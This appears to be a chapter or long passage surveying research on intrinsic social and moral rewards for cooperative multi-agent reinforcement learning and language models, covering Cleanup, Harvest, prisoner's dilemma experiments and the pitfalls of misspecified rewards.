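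Selfish learners do badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained agents without any social reward. The group's total reward settled at about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, the same total a group gets in Harvest if everyone picks apples as fast as possible.

One reason is that an agent that holds back or cleans takes the whole loss itself but gets only about a fifth of the benefit. Another is that future rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, an apple that would have grown back 200 steps later counts for only 13% as much as one eaten now. The agent also has to connect the loss of that later apple with its own earlier act while four other agents keep changing their behaviour.

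Hughes and colleagues argue against rewarding every agent with the group's total reward. Each agent would then get reward for things it had no part in, which makes it hard to learn which of its own actions helped. The problem gets worse as the group grows.

### The inequity aversion formula

Hughes and colleagues instead borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often share money when they could keep it. For player i in a group of N, with points r, the formula is

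reward = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Each sum runs over the other players j. The first penalty applies when another player is ahead of the agent, and the second when the agent is ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt, so α is the envy coefficient and β the guilt coefficient.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 points if it cooperates too. If it defects, it gets 4 points but ends up 4 points ahead of the other agent, so its reward is 4 − 4β, where β is the guilt coefficient. Cooperating is therefore better if β is above 1/4.

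Against a defector, an agent that cooperates gets 0 points and is 4 points behind, so its reward is −4α. If it defects, both players get 1 point and no penalty. Because −4α is less than 1 for any envy coefficient α, the agent does better by defecting.

Two agents with guilt coefficients above 1/4 can therefore settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what each expects of the other. With a guilt coefficient of 0.5 and no envy, an agent does better by cooperating if the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate. If the agent also has an envy coefficient of 0.5, the other has to be more than 75% likely to cooperate, because envy further lowers the agent's reward when it cooperates and the other defects.

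Envy can also make an agent prefer an outcome that is worse for everybody, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose an agent with an envy coefficient of α = 0.5 can choose either 2 points for each player, or 3 for itself and 9 for the other. The equal outcome is worth 2 to the agent and the unequal one is worth 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, so it chooses the equal outcome, even though this leaves it with 1 point less and the other player with 7 less. Any α above 1/6 would lead to the same choice in this example.

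Hughes and colleagues observed levelling down in a small simulation. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one of which had twice as many apples. The agent in the poorer room could press a button that removed the remaining apples from the richer room. Selfish agents never pressed it, since they gained nothing from it, but envious agents did. In a companion game, one agent had all the apples and could send the uneaten ones to the other. Guilty agents did this significantly more often than selfish ones, even though it could only reduce their own points.

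### Guilt and envy in the two games

In a long game, players rarely eat at the same moment, so comparing their points at a single step would make whoever had just eaten seem far ahead. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals that fade over time. The penalties apply again at every step, so the effect of small coefficients adds up. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If the totals fade by 2.5% per step, an agent that stays ahead of all the others loses 0.05 points to guilt for an apple at the first step, slightly less at the next, and about 2 points altogether before discounting, which is more than the 1 point it got for the apple.

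Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. A guilty agent is penalized for being ahead, and it soon learns to reduce the penalty by cleaning, which grows apples for the others. Envy did not help, because fining a player who doesn't clean does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped a lot, even when just one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined players who picked too many apples, so they learned to pick fewer. But the group lost a large part of its points to fines.

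Hughes and colleagues also delayed the penalties, and the benefit of both guilt and envy disappeared. This suggests that the penalties work largely because they arrive soon after the selfish act, when an agent can still connect the two.

Later results support the finding for Cleanup but not the one for Harvest. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents on their own versions of the games with a different learning algorithm. In Cleanup, five inequity-averse agents collected 964 points per episode, while selfish ones collected 248. In Harvest, seven inequity-averse agents averaged −1,935 points, while selfish ones averaged 211. Only fines can produce such a low score, so the agents must have been firing at one another. Results varied enormously across the eight training runs behind this average, so fining evidently got out of hand in some runs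 and not in others. Relying on envy to protect an orchard therefore risks excessive fining.

### Caring about the average, and rewards for influence

Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology, describes how much someone cares about others compared with themselves. It expresses this as an angle φ:

social reward = cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × average outcome of the others

An agent at 0° gives weight only to its own reward, and an agent at 45° gives equal weight to its own reward and the average reward of the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with this reward cooperates once φ exceeds about 18°. At that angle, the weight on the other player's reward is 1/3 of the weight on its own, which is the threshold worked out earlier. In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents different orientations and studied how the mix of orientations in a group affects the group's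 behaviour.

Mohamed and colleagues tested a version of this reward that also adds the agent's own points. Five agents using it collected 1,405 points in Cleanup, far more than the inequity-averse agents. But the poorest agent ended up with 5 points on average, and the two poorest did 86% of the cleaning. The formula allows this because it uses only the average of the other agents' points. Four companions with 400, 400, 400 and 0 points have the same average as four with 300 each.

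In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for influencing what others do. For example, another player might go to the apple field with probability 0.9 if the agent cleans the river, but only 0.5 if it doesn't. The agent earns a reward because its choice affects what the other player does. In one version, the agent learns to predict the others' actions from those it has observed, so it doesn't need to know their rewards.

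This reward can help agents coordinate, but it does not depend on how others fare. An agent influences others whether it drives them out of the orchard with fines or attracts them to the field by cleaning. A designer who wants agents to care about others would have to add something that distinguishes these two cases.

### Finding the coefficients

Hughes and colleagues chose their coefficients by trying many values, while Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to shape the intrinsic rewards. Agents from a population of 50 played Cleanup or Harvest in groups of five. Each agent had a small neural network that turned the recent points of all five players into an intrinsic reward. Every so often, the algorithm replaced less successful reward networks with slightly altered copies of more successful ones.

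The outcome depended on how the algorithm measured success. The rewards evolved to be mostly selfish when groups formed at random and each agent had its own reward network, scored by that agent's points. These agents did no better than ordinary learners in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. An agent with an altruistic reward helps the whole group but gives up points of its own, so it tends to lose out to its selfish companions.

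Wang and colleagues found two ways around this. The first ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped agents of similar rank, so that altruists mostly benefited other altruists. The second gave all five players in a game the same reward network and judged that network by the group's total points, but judged each agent's policy by its own points. Both worked about as well as Hughes and colleagues' inequity aversion.

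The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other players' gains rewarding. In Harvest, the network developed two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues think may have helped stop others from picking too many apples. One social preference may therefore not suit every situation.

The designers still had to choose the measure of success, as in any automatic search for a reward. For the shared network they used the players' total points, which ignores how equally the players divide them. The results also suggest that if every owner tuned an agent's reward for the owner's own benefit, the agents would probably end up selfish, even if all the owners would be better off with cooperative ones.

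Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to take the coefficient from human data instead. They used an existing dataset in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too, and regularly rated their happiness. A partner's bad result appeared to lower people's happiness more if they had made the choice themselves than if the partner had. Mehta and Shah took the difference, 1.118, as the guilt weight w for pairs of artificial agents that faced similar choices:

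reward for the agent that chooses = own payoff − w × partner's shortfall after a risky choice

The shortfall is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average. The table shows how often agents with different weights chose the safe option.

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 0.459 |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 0.484 |

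The agents with the weight from human data come closest to people, but this is weak evidence that their guilt resembles human guilt. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, or from 5. Mehta and Shah acknowledge that it is not statistically significant and treat it only as a starting assumption. The weight also measures happiness points per bad result, but the formula multiplies it by a shortfall in payoff, so there is no particular reason for the scales to match. Mehta and Shah also trained each kind of agent only once. An agent that tossed a coin would choose the safe option half the time, which is closer to the human rate than any of these agents came. Showing a real resemblance would require checking whether the agents play safe in the same situations as people do.

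### When agents cannot see how others fare

Every reward in this section except influence depends on how well other agents are doing, and in the experiments the simulation gave each agent the others' exact points. A common objection is that real agents lack this information. For example, a self-driving car cannot read the reward signal of a car from another manufacturer.

Mohamed and colleagues designed their agents to meet this objection. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then uses what it has learned to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees happening to them, as if it were in their place. If eating an apple earned it a point, it predicts that another agent also gains a point by eating one. The agent uses these estimates in place of the others' true rewards.

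They tried this with several social preferences, including inequity aversion and a simple benevolence that adds the others' average outcome. They also tried two ways of using the estimates. One adds the social preference to the reward, as usual. The other leaves the reward unchanged and reinforces an action more strongly if things then go better than expected for the others. This second method isn't strictly an intrinsic reward, although it serves the same purpose. The table shows results for five agents in Cleanup, averaged over eight training runs.

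| Agents | How they judge others | Total points | Points of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | not at all | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent | true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent | estimates, used to reinforce actions | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse | true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse | estimates, added to the reward | 1,353 | 252 |

Agents without access to others' rewards thus cooperated far better than selfish ones. The inequity-averse agents that used estimates also shared the cleaning and the apples almost equally, with each agent taking about a fifth of both. Among the benevolent agents with access to others' true rewards, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

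These results do not show that estimates are better than true rewards. The inequity-averse agents with estimates also had a forecast of what each agent was about to earn, which the agents with true rewards in the table lacked. Without the forecast, an agent that is cleaning looks poor, even though apples will soon grow for it, so the others are penalized for being ahead and stop eating. Adding the forecast doubled the group's total. The benevolent agents' fairness likewise came from how they used the estimates. When Mohamed and colleagues added the same estimates to the reward instead, the total rose to 1,512 and the poorest agent again got nothing.

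In Harvest, benevolent agents did best among those using estimated rewards. They collected a total of 416 points, twice as many as selfish agents. Benevolent agents using true rewards collected 657, but one agent took about 560 of those points.

Mohamed and colleagues then limited each agent's view to a small window around it. The benevolent agents still did well in Cleanup, with about 1,280 points, but the inequity-averse ones collected nothing. Their estimates of others' rewards remained accurate, but the forecast failed because it had to evaluate positions using parts of the map that the agent had never seen from those positions. Adding the forecast to agents with true rewards also ruined their cooperation.

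A third game, Escape Room, is about who should take a loss that not everyone has to take. A door opens if three of five agents pull a lever in the same step. An agent loses 1 point for pulling and earns 10 for leaving through the door. Successful groups reached the best possible total of 17, but the same two agents left every time and the same three pulled the lever. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent keep a record of everyone's estimated earnings over many episodes and reduced the reward of agents that had been ahead. The agents then shared the task of pulling the lever, and even the lowest earner made a net gain, but the total fell to about 13. The agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, so exactly three did so only 18% of the time.

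This work answers only part of the objection. The agents did not need to see others' rewards, but during training they still received everything the others observed and did, and a delivery robot cannot observe everything a pedestrian does. The method also assumes that the same events are good or bad for everyone, which is the limit mentioned earlier with the robot that cannot drown. When two of the five agents in Cleanup valued apples twice as much as the others, the groups still cooperated, but no group gave these two agents more or fewer apples, whether or not its members could see true rewards.

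### Selfish agents in the group

Another objection is that selfish agents will exploit kind ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can exploit an agent that puts enough weight on the other player's points, because it cooperates even with defectors. An agent with guilt avoids this by cooperating only if it expects the other to cooperate. Guilt gives less protection in Cleanup, because cleaning the river also benefits agents that don't help.

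Hughes and colleagues found support for this in mixed groups. They describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because cooperation in Cleanup required a group made up mostly of guilty agents. In Harvest, one envious agent among four selfish ones was enough, because it could make selfish behaviour unrewarding. The objection is therefore stronger against agents that only give than against agents that can also punish, although fines reduce reward.

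Agents can exploit each other without being selfish. All five of Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents had the same social preference, yet some of them relied on the others' cleaning.

Reputation can protect cooperators without fines. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) studied ten agents that played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 5. Each agent could see whether its partner had a good or bad reputation. Agents earned a good reputation by cooperating with partners who had a good one and defecting against partners who had a bad one.

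Reputation alone made almost no difference, and ordinary learners mostly defected, because an agent gains nothing from a good reputation if everyone else ignores reputations and defects. Earlier evolutionary models had predicted about 70% cooperation under the same conditions.

Anastassacos and colleagues then added fixed agents that always cooperated with partners in good standing and defected against the rest. When these agents made up 20% of the population, the learning agents reliably came to cooperate and adopted the same policy.

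They also tried an intrinsic reward based on introspection. Besides its actual payoff, an agent got the payoff it would have had against a copy of itself. Leaving reputations aside, cooperating costs the agent 1 point in the real encounter but earns 4 points more than defecting in the imagined one, so cooperating is better if the imagined payoff has more than a fifth of the weight in the reward.

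Introspection alone raised cooperation to at most 75%. It gave agents a reason to cooperate, but some of them learned to cooperate with partners labelled good and others with partners labelled bad. Combining it with 5% fixed agents brought cooperation to at least 90%. (The paper is inconsistent about which weight for introspection works best, so it offers little guidance on setting one.)

The task became harder when the agents also had to judge one another's reputations. With half the population fixed and no introspection, the learners cooperated with one another only 30% of the time. Adding introspection raised this to 80%. A minority of reciprocators can thus protect cooperation from selfish learners, but it has to be much larger if nobody enforces a common standard of good conduct.

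Rewards like these can also lead agents to cooperate when they shouldn't. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, had pairs of agents decide whether to put 4 coins each into a common pot, which the game multiplied by a factor and split equally. At a factor of 3.5, contributing is best for both the agent and the pair. At 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.5, contributing is wasteful, since two contributors end up with 2 coins each instead of 4. The agents saw only a noisy reading of the factor.

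| Factor | Best course for the pair | Share contributing, no intrinsic reward | Share contributing, with introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | keep the coins | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | contribute | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 3.5 | contribute | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Introspection made the agents contribute more in every game, including the one with a factor of 0.5, where contributing hurt them both. The noise probably explains much of this. When the true factor is 0.5, about 40% of the readings are above 1, and at those readings an agent playing a copy of itself would do better to contribute. When fixed agents that followed the reputation rule made up half the population, the share contributing at a factor of 0.5 rose to 0.34. Adding introspection to the learners' reward in that population lowered the share to 0.15.

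## Experiments with moral rules written as rewards

A moral rule can score an agent's own conduct, whereas a social preference scores how other players fare. For example, the rule might penalise an agent for betraying someone who has just cooperated. Researchers first tested moral rewards on simple learners and have since used them to train language models. Because a language model reads a description of its situation, it might also apply a rule learned in one game to others.

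### Moral judgements in text games

Some of the early work took its moral reward from a classifier, a program trained to tell good behaviour from bad. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier reads a description of an action and estimates whether it was acceptable. Its accuracy was up to 90% on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other kinds of text.

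Al Nahian and colleagues built three small text games in which an agent could complete its task in morally better or worse ways. In one, the agent plays a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat up an informant and shoot the robber, or do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender. The violent route is shorter, so an agent rewarded only for completing the task is likely to take it.

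Adding the classifier's score to the task reward was hard to tune. The agent could favour one reward over the other, or settle on a compromise that was neither decent nor successful. Policy shaping, in which the agent learns from the task reward and the classifier re-ranks its options at every step, worked better. The same classifier can serve many tasks, but its scores depend on the wording of each action's description. Al Nahian and colleagues had 50 people write the descriptions so that the results would not depend on the researchers' own wording.

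Later experiments used larger test sets. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures with labels for morally relevant actions. They found that a moral classifier could steer agents away from bad actions without lowering their scores. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 interactive stories. Agents trained to score points in these stories tended to use unethical means, and steering them reduced the harm.

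### A small language model with four rewards

Tennant and colleagues (2023, 2024) hand-wrote utilitarian, rule-based and virtue-based rewards for simple learners, which they studied first in pairs and then in mixed populations. The virtue-based rewards scored traits such as fairness or kindness. Some kinds of moral agent steered selfish ones towards cooperation. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) summarise this work as showing that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may leave agents more open to exploitation.

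Tennant and colleagues then trained Gemma2-2b-it, an open language model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt gave the payoff table and both players' previous moves. They called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, so that the model would not just repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. They also asked which action would earn the highest possible score in points, so an agent with a moral reward had to learn to choose against the wording of the question.

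The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes answers more likely if they earned more reward than expected, and changes the model only a little at a time. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of five rounds against tit-for-tat, and Tennant and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds. The agent lost 6 points for any answer other than the two labels. In about one in six early runs, the model never produced a valid answer, and the researchers excluded these runs from their analysis.

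The table shows which move each reward favours if only the current round counts, and what the agents learned.

| Reward | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Behaviour learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | defecting is worth 1 more | defecting is worth 1 more | defected |
| Rule: lose 3 for defecting on a cooperator | cooperating is worth 3 more | no difference | almost never broke the rule, and preferred cooperating in general |
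| Sum of both players' points (utilitarian) | cooperating is worth 2 more | cooperating is worth 2 more | mutual cooperation |
| Own points plus the rule | cooperating is worth 2 more | defecting is worth 1 more | cooperated about half the time, and avoided breaking the rule |

Each agent's behaviour fits its reward. When two models learned by playing each other, the results were similar, with slightly more defection under the last two rewards. The experiment shows that a reward of this kind can change what a small language model does in the game it was trained on, but it is less clear what the agents learned.

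### Whether later rounds counted

The selfish agent's defection is puzzling at first, because a selfish agent that looks far enough ahead does better by cooperating with a fixed tit-for-tat player. Tennant and colleagues describe the defection as a classic equilibrium, but that doesn't explain why a far-sighted agent would defect.

The likely explanation is that training ignored how an answer affected rewards in later rounds. Tennant and colleagues define each reward for a single round and mention no discounting across rounds. They used the TRL software library, whose PPO trainer ordinarily treats each prompt and answer as a complete episode, so an answer gets credit only for its immediate reward. When tit-for-tat retaliates, the loss counts against the agent's next answer, so defecting always looks one point better.

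The behavior of the agent rewarded for both its own points and following the rule supports this explanation. Its best short-sighted policy is to copy the opponent's previous move, which is also what tit-for-tat does. Each episode began with randomly chosen previous moves, and two players that copy each other keep swapping these moves, so they cooperate half the time on average. The agent cooperated about that often. An agent that gave enough weight to later rounds would have had a reason to break the cycle by cooperating.

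The selfish agent is therefore a fair comparison for a moral agent that also considers only the current round, but we can learn little from it about what moral rewards would add for an agent that plans ahead.

The agent trained on the rule came to prefer cooperation in general, even though the rule doesn't cover what to do after a defection. The opponent may explain part of this result too. Suppose an agent follows the rule and tosses a coin whenever the opponent defected last time. If the coin toss leads it to cooperate, tit-for-tat cooperates in return, and the rule then requires the agent to cooperate again. Over five rounds from a random start, this agent cooperates about 84% of the time without any preference for cooperating.

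Learning may also have spilled over from one situation to the other. The same network produces the answer in both, so training that makes "action2" less likely after cooperation can also make it less likely after defection. The reward does not correct this, because it favors neither action after a defection. The preference did not last. In later tests against an opponent that moved at random, the agent mostly defected after a defection, a choice determined by something other than the rule.

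### Retraining selfish agents

Developers often want to change the behaviour of an existing model. Tennant and colleagues tried this by training agents on their own points for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. The agents became more cooperative, but by the end of training they cooperated less than agents trained only on the moral reward for 1,000 episodes. The two groups played similarly when tested afterwards.

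The selfish training seems to have left some traces. In a vaguer test, the prompt mentioned a game and the other player's last move but gave no payoffs. The agent trained only on the rule tended to answer cooperation with cooperation. The agent that had first been selfish tended to answer defection with defection, like the agent trained only on its own points. Both responses are compatible with the rule, so the moral reward penalized neither.

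### What carried over to other games

Tennant and colleagues tested their agents on four other two-player games against an opponent that moved at random. They measured moral regret, which is the highest moral reward the agent could have earned minus the moral reward it earned.

The agent trained on the sum of both players' points almost always cooperated, whatever the payoffs and whatever the opponent had done. This is the best policy in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating always raises the total by 2 points. The next table shows how this policy does in other games. The first three columns give the two players' total points, and the last two give the average total against a random opponent. The averages were calculated from the payoffs, not taken from published results.

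| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Both defect | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Always cooperating also maximises total welfare in the stag hunt and in chicken, and makes no difference to it in Bach or Stravinsky. Defective coordination is the only game in which an agent that maximises total welfare would act differently from one that always cooperates. In that game, the agent achieved a quarter of the possible welfare.

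Tennant and colleagues suggest that the agent learned a bias towards cooperation because cooperation was always right in training. They also consider the possibility that it may have been unable to use the opponent's previous move. The second explanation seems less likely, since the rule-trained agent used the same model and did respond to previous moves. A random opponent's last move also does not help predict its next one, so the agent only had to read the payoffs in defective coordination.

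The rule-trained agent had very little regret in any of the games. But the rule makes much less moral sense outside the prisoner's dilemma. In defective coordination, the move called "cooperating" can earn each player 1 point, while the one called "defecting" can earn each player 4. An agent that refuses to "defect" on a "cooperator" does not help the other player, yet this counts as a success on the regret measure.

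### Labels or meanings

In these tests, Tennant and colleagues renamed the moves "action3" and "action4" to check that the agents were not just repeating a memorised word. But action3 meant cooperating, as action1 had in training, so the cooperative move still had the lower number.

They also ran a stricter test that kept the original labels but swapped their meanings. The selfish agent kept choosing action2, which now meant cooperating, so it looked very moral. The agents trained on moral rewards looked worse for the same reason. Tennant and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the meaning of the labels and could not reason about them in reverse. One could equally say that it had learned which label to choose and largely ignored the payoff table, which gave the new meanings.

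The position of a move in the table also affected the agents' choices. Swapping only the rows or only the columns made little difference. When Tennant and colleagues swapped both, the selfish agents still picked the move in the bottom left corner, which made them appear more cooperative than the moral agents.

Training had less effect as the prompts differed more from the original format. When the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table, the agents behaved much as before. In another prompt, two friends share a flat, and each can clean it or wait for the other to clean. The agents' choices were then closer to random, though agents with moral rewards still leaned towards cleaning and the selfish agent towards waiting. This prompt is the most like an everyday moral choice, so the weak effect of training here matters more than the strong effect on games with a payoff table.

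The tests also could not show whether training a model works better than telling it to care about a moral value. Tennant and colleagues tried this instruction on the untrained model, but the model rarely gave a valid answer with or without it.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Tennant and colleagues' agents answered with a single label and could not explain their choices. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) instead trained a model to write out its reasoning about moral dilemmas, and rewarded both the reasoning and the decision. They took 680 dilemmas on which people disagree, each with two options. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose between the options according to utilitarian ethics, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do.

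They trained three copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, one for each framework. The reward was the sum of two parts:

- Decision: 3 points for the option that fits the framework, −1 for the other option, and −3 if the decision is unclear.
- Keywords: 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the framework, up to 2 points.

The cap keeps keywords from making up for a wrong decision. A wrong answer full of keywords gets 1 point, while a right answer without any gets 3. But a right answer with seven keywords gets 5, whether or not they had anything to do with the choice. The reward therefore encourages a model to use a framework's vocabulary but does not measure whether the model reasons with that framework.

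The models were trained on 119 dilemmas where the frameworks disagree and tested on 50 others. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly each model's choices leaned towards the framework it was trained on.

| Framework | Before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Duty-based | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.586 |

These scores are not shares of choices. An and Du first work out how often a model's choices match each framework's labels, then convert these shares with a formula:

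score = e^(share matched / τ) / sum of the same term for all three frameworks

The smaller the constant τ, the more the formula magnifies differences. With τ = 0.1, for example, a model would score 0.964 if it matched the utilitarian labels 70% of the time, the virtue labels 32% and the duty labels 28%. That would be a real shift, but smaller than the score suggests.

An and Du also picked each model's best score on the test dilemmas, so the results probably look better than they would on new dilemmas. The duty-based model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

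The paper attributes the failure with virtue ethics to the model's initial preference for that framework. This explanation is not very convincing, because a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement. Only one model was trained per framework, so chance may also have played a part.

The reward also teaches the model Claude's interpretation of utilitarianism, which can be disputed. In one dilemma, an enemy soldier is wounded and cannot fight, but will recover unless the agent acts. Claude labelled killing him as the utilitarian choice. Killing such a soldier is a war crime, and a utilitarian could well object that wars become far worse if armies stop sparing the wounded.

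*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) brings rewards for reasoning into Tennant and colleagues' game and uses larger models, two Gemma models and a Llama model with between 8 and 27 billion parameters. In one condition, another language model grades the written reasoning from 0 to 4, and this grade replaces the moral reward for actions. The grade depends partly on whether the reasoning follows a rule-based ethic and supports the chosen action. Nobody has checked the grades against human moral judgements, as the paper acknowledges, so a model could earn a high grade for reasoning that people would reject.

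### Training on computed choices

If a designer can write a value as a formula, there is an alternative to learning by trial and error. One can use the formula to calculate the best choice in many situations and train the model to imitate it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and judged strategies by this formula:

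value of a strategy = (1 − κ) × own points against a typical opponent + κ × own points if the opponent used the same strategy

The second term follows Immanuel Kant's idea that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. It closely resembles the introspection reward in the reputation experiments. Lu and colleagues made a selfish agent with κ = 0 and a moral agent with κ = 0.5. Each learned from 400 worked examples with different payoffs.

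The table shows how often GPT-4o cooperated in six versions of the game, before and after training, next to results from an earlier study of 112 people.

| Player | Moving first | Second, after cooperation | Second, after defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Selfish agent | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Moral agent | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

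GPT-4o was thus already slightly more cooperative than the moral agent. But it cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the payoffs, while the moral agent responded to them somewhat. In one version, a player who betrays a cooperator gets 90 points and the cooperator gets 10, while two cooperators get 45 each. If everyone cooperated when moving first and betrayed when moving second, they would average 50 points, so both parts of the formula favour betrayal. When the first mover had cooperated, the moral agent betrayed it 68% of the time and the untrained model 10%.

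The moral agent did not follow the formula exactly. In the next version, mutual cooperation earns 55 each, which is 5 more than the average from betrayal. But betraying a cooperator still earns 35 extra points, and the agent believed that 90% of first movers would cooperate. With equal weight on the two terms, betrayal scores about 5 points higher, yet the agent cooperated every time.

The selfish agent always cooperated when moving first, although this was a bad choice given its beliefs about its opponents. Lu and colleagues suspect this came from the training examples, many of which they had chosen because cooperating first was the best move. The agent appears to have learned the usual answer instead of the calculation, even though every example showed the calculation. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agent similarly learned to cooperate instead of raising total welfare.

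Lu and colleagues also estimated which preferences would best explain each agent's choices. The moral agent's estimated κ was 0.41, close to the intended 0.5. Its estimated guilt coefficient was 0.44, although the formula has no guilt term. The untrained model's guilt coefficient was 0.61, so some of its earlier tendencies may have survived training. Lu and colleagues treat these figures as summaries of behaviour and do not claim that they describe what happens inside the model.

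Training carried over to some quite different tasks. In a simulated market with two sellers, the moral agent set lower prices than the selfish agent or the untrained model when the prompt encouraged collusion. When the prompt emphasised competition, the moral agent even charged less than the competitive price. These results are more encouraging than those on the shared flat, but they do not show that imitation works better than reward, because GPT-4o is a far more capable model than Gemma2-2b-it.

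Lu and colleagues also compared training with prompting. When they prompted GPT-4o to be selfish or moral, it cooperated at high rates either way, and its choices depended little on the payoffs. They used short instructions and acknowledge that more detailed ones might work better.

Imitation needs a correct answer for every example, which is easy to calculate in a small game. A reward only needs to score what the agent tries, so it also suits tasks where nobody knows the best move. With either method, the agent can learn only the values that the designer's formula expresses.

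### How models behave without a moral reward

Backmann and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 or earlier without giving them any moral training, which provides a baseline for judging what a moral reward adds. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Some versions had no moral content. In others, the players were business partners who had promised to report their earnings truthfully, or companies that could profit by violating users' privacy or polluting.

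The table shows how often some of the models cooperated. For the public goods game, it shows the share of their money they contributed.

| Model | No moral content (%) | Moral content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

Every model cooperated more when the story had moral content, but none did so consistently. All of them cooperated less when a low score could end the game early, and less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. Rewording the prompts made little difference in a small check on two models.

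In Backmann and colleagues' games without moral content, GPT-4o cooperated in only 20% of cases, while in Lu and colleagues' games it almost always cooperated. The set-ups differ in many ways. Backmann and colleagues' games ran for several rounds, for example, and half of the fixed opponents always defected. The difference in cooperation is larger than most effects of moral training, so a trained model should be tested in exactly the same way as the untrained one.

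Backmann and colleagues count every defection as immoral, even against a partner who always defects. An agent that followed Tennant and colleagues' rule perfectly would cooperate with the cooperative opponents and could defect against the others, so it might score only about 50%. The fault could lie in the agent or in the measure, depending on the scenario used in the game. If a business partner keeps breaking a contract, many people would consider it fair to stop honouring it. But a company that violates its users' privacy because a competitor does so harms people who have done nothing wrong.

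Neither of Tennant and colleagues' moral rewards would protect these users. The rule would allow a company to violate their privacy once its competitor had done so. Rewarding the sum of both players' points would not help much either, because the users' losses are not part of anyone's score. In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, a company that violates privacy takes customers from a competitor that respects it, so the total profit is the same as when both companies respect privacy. An agent rewarded with that total would have no reason to prefer either outcome.

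## Misspecified rewards in training and in use

Designers can misstate a value in several ways, and these errors need different remedies. They can leave out some of the people affected, as a reward for the companies' total profit does. They can also choose the wrong principle, measure the right one badly, give it the wrong weight, or mistake one group's morality for everyone's.

### Five ways to misstate a value

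A designer who wants people to do well but rewards equality has chosen the wrong principle. Hughes and colleagues' envious agents, for example, removed apples from the richer room and helped nobody. A more accurate measure of equality would not fix this. To find such errors, the designer has to look for cases where following the principle perfectly leads to a result people reject.

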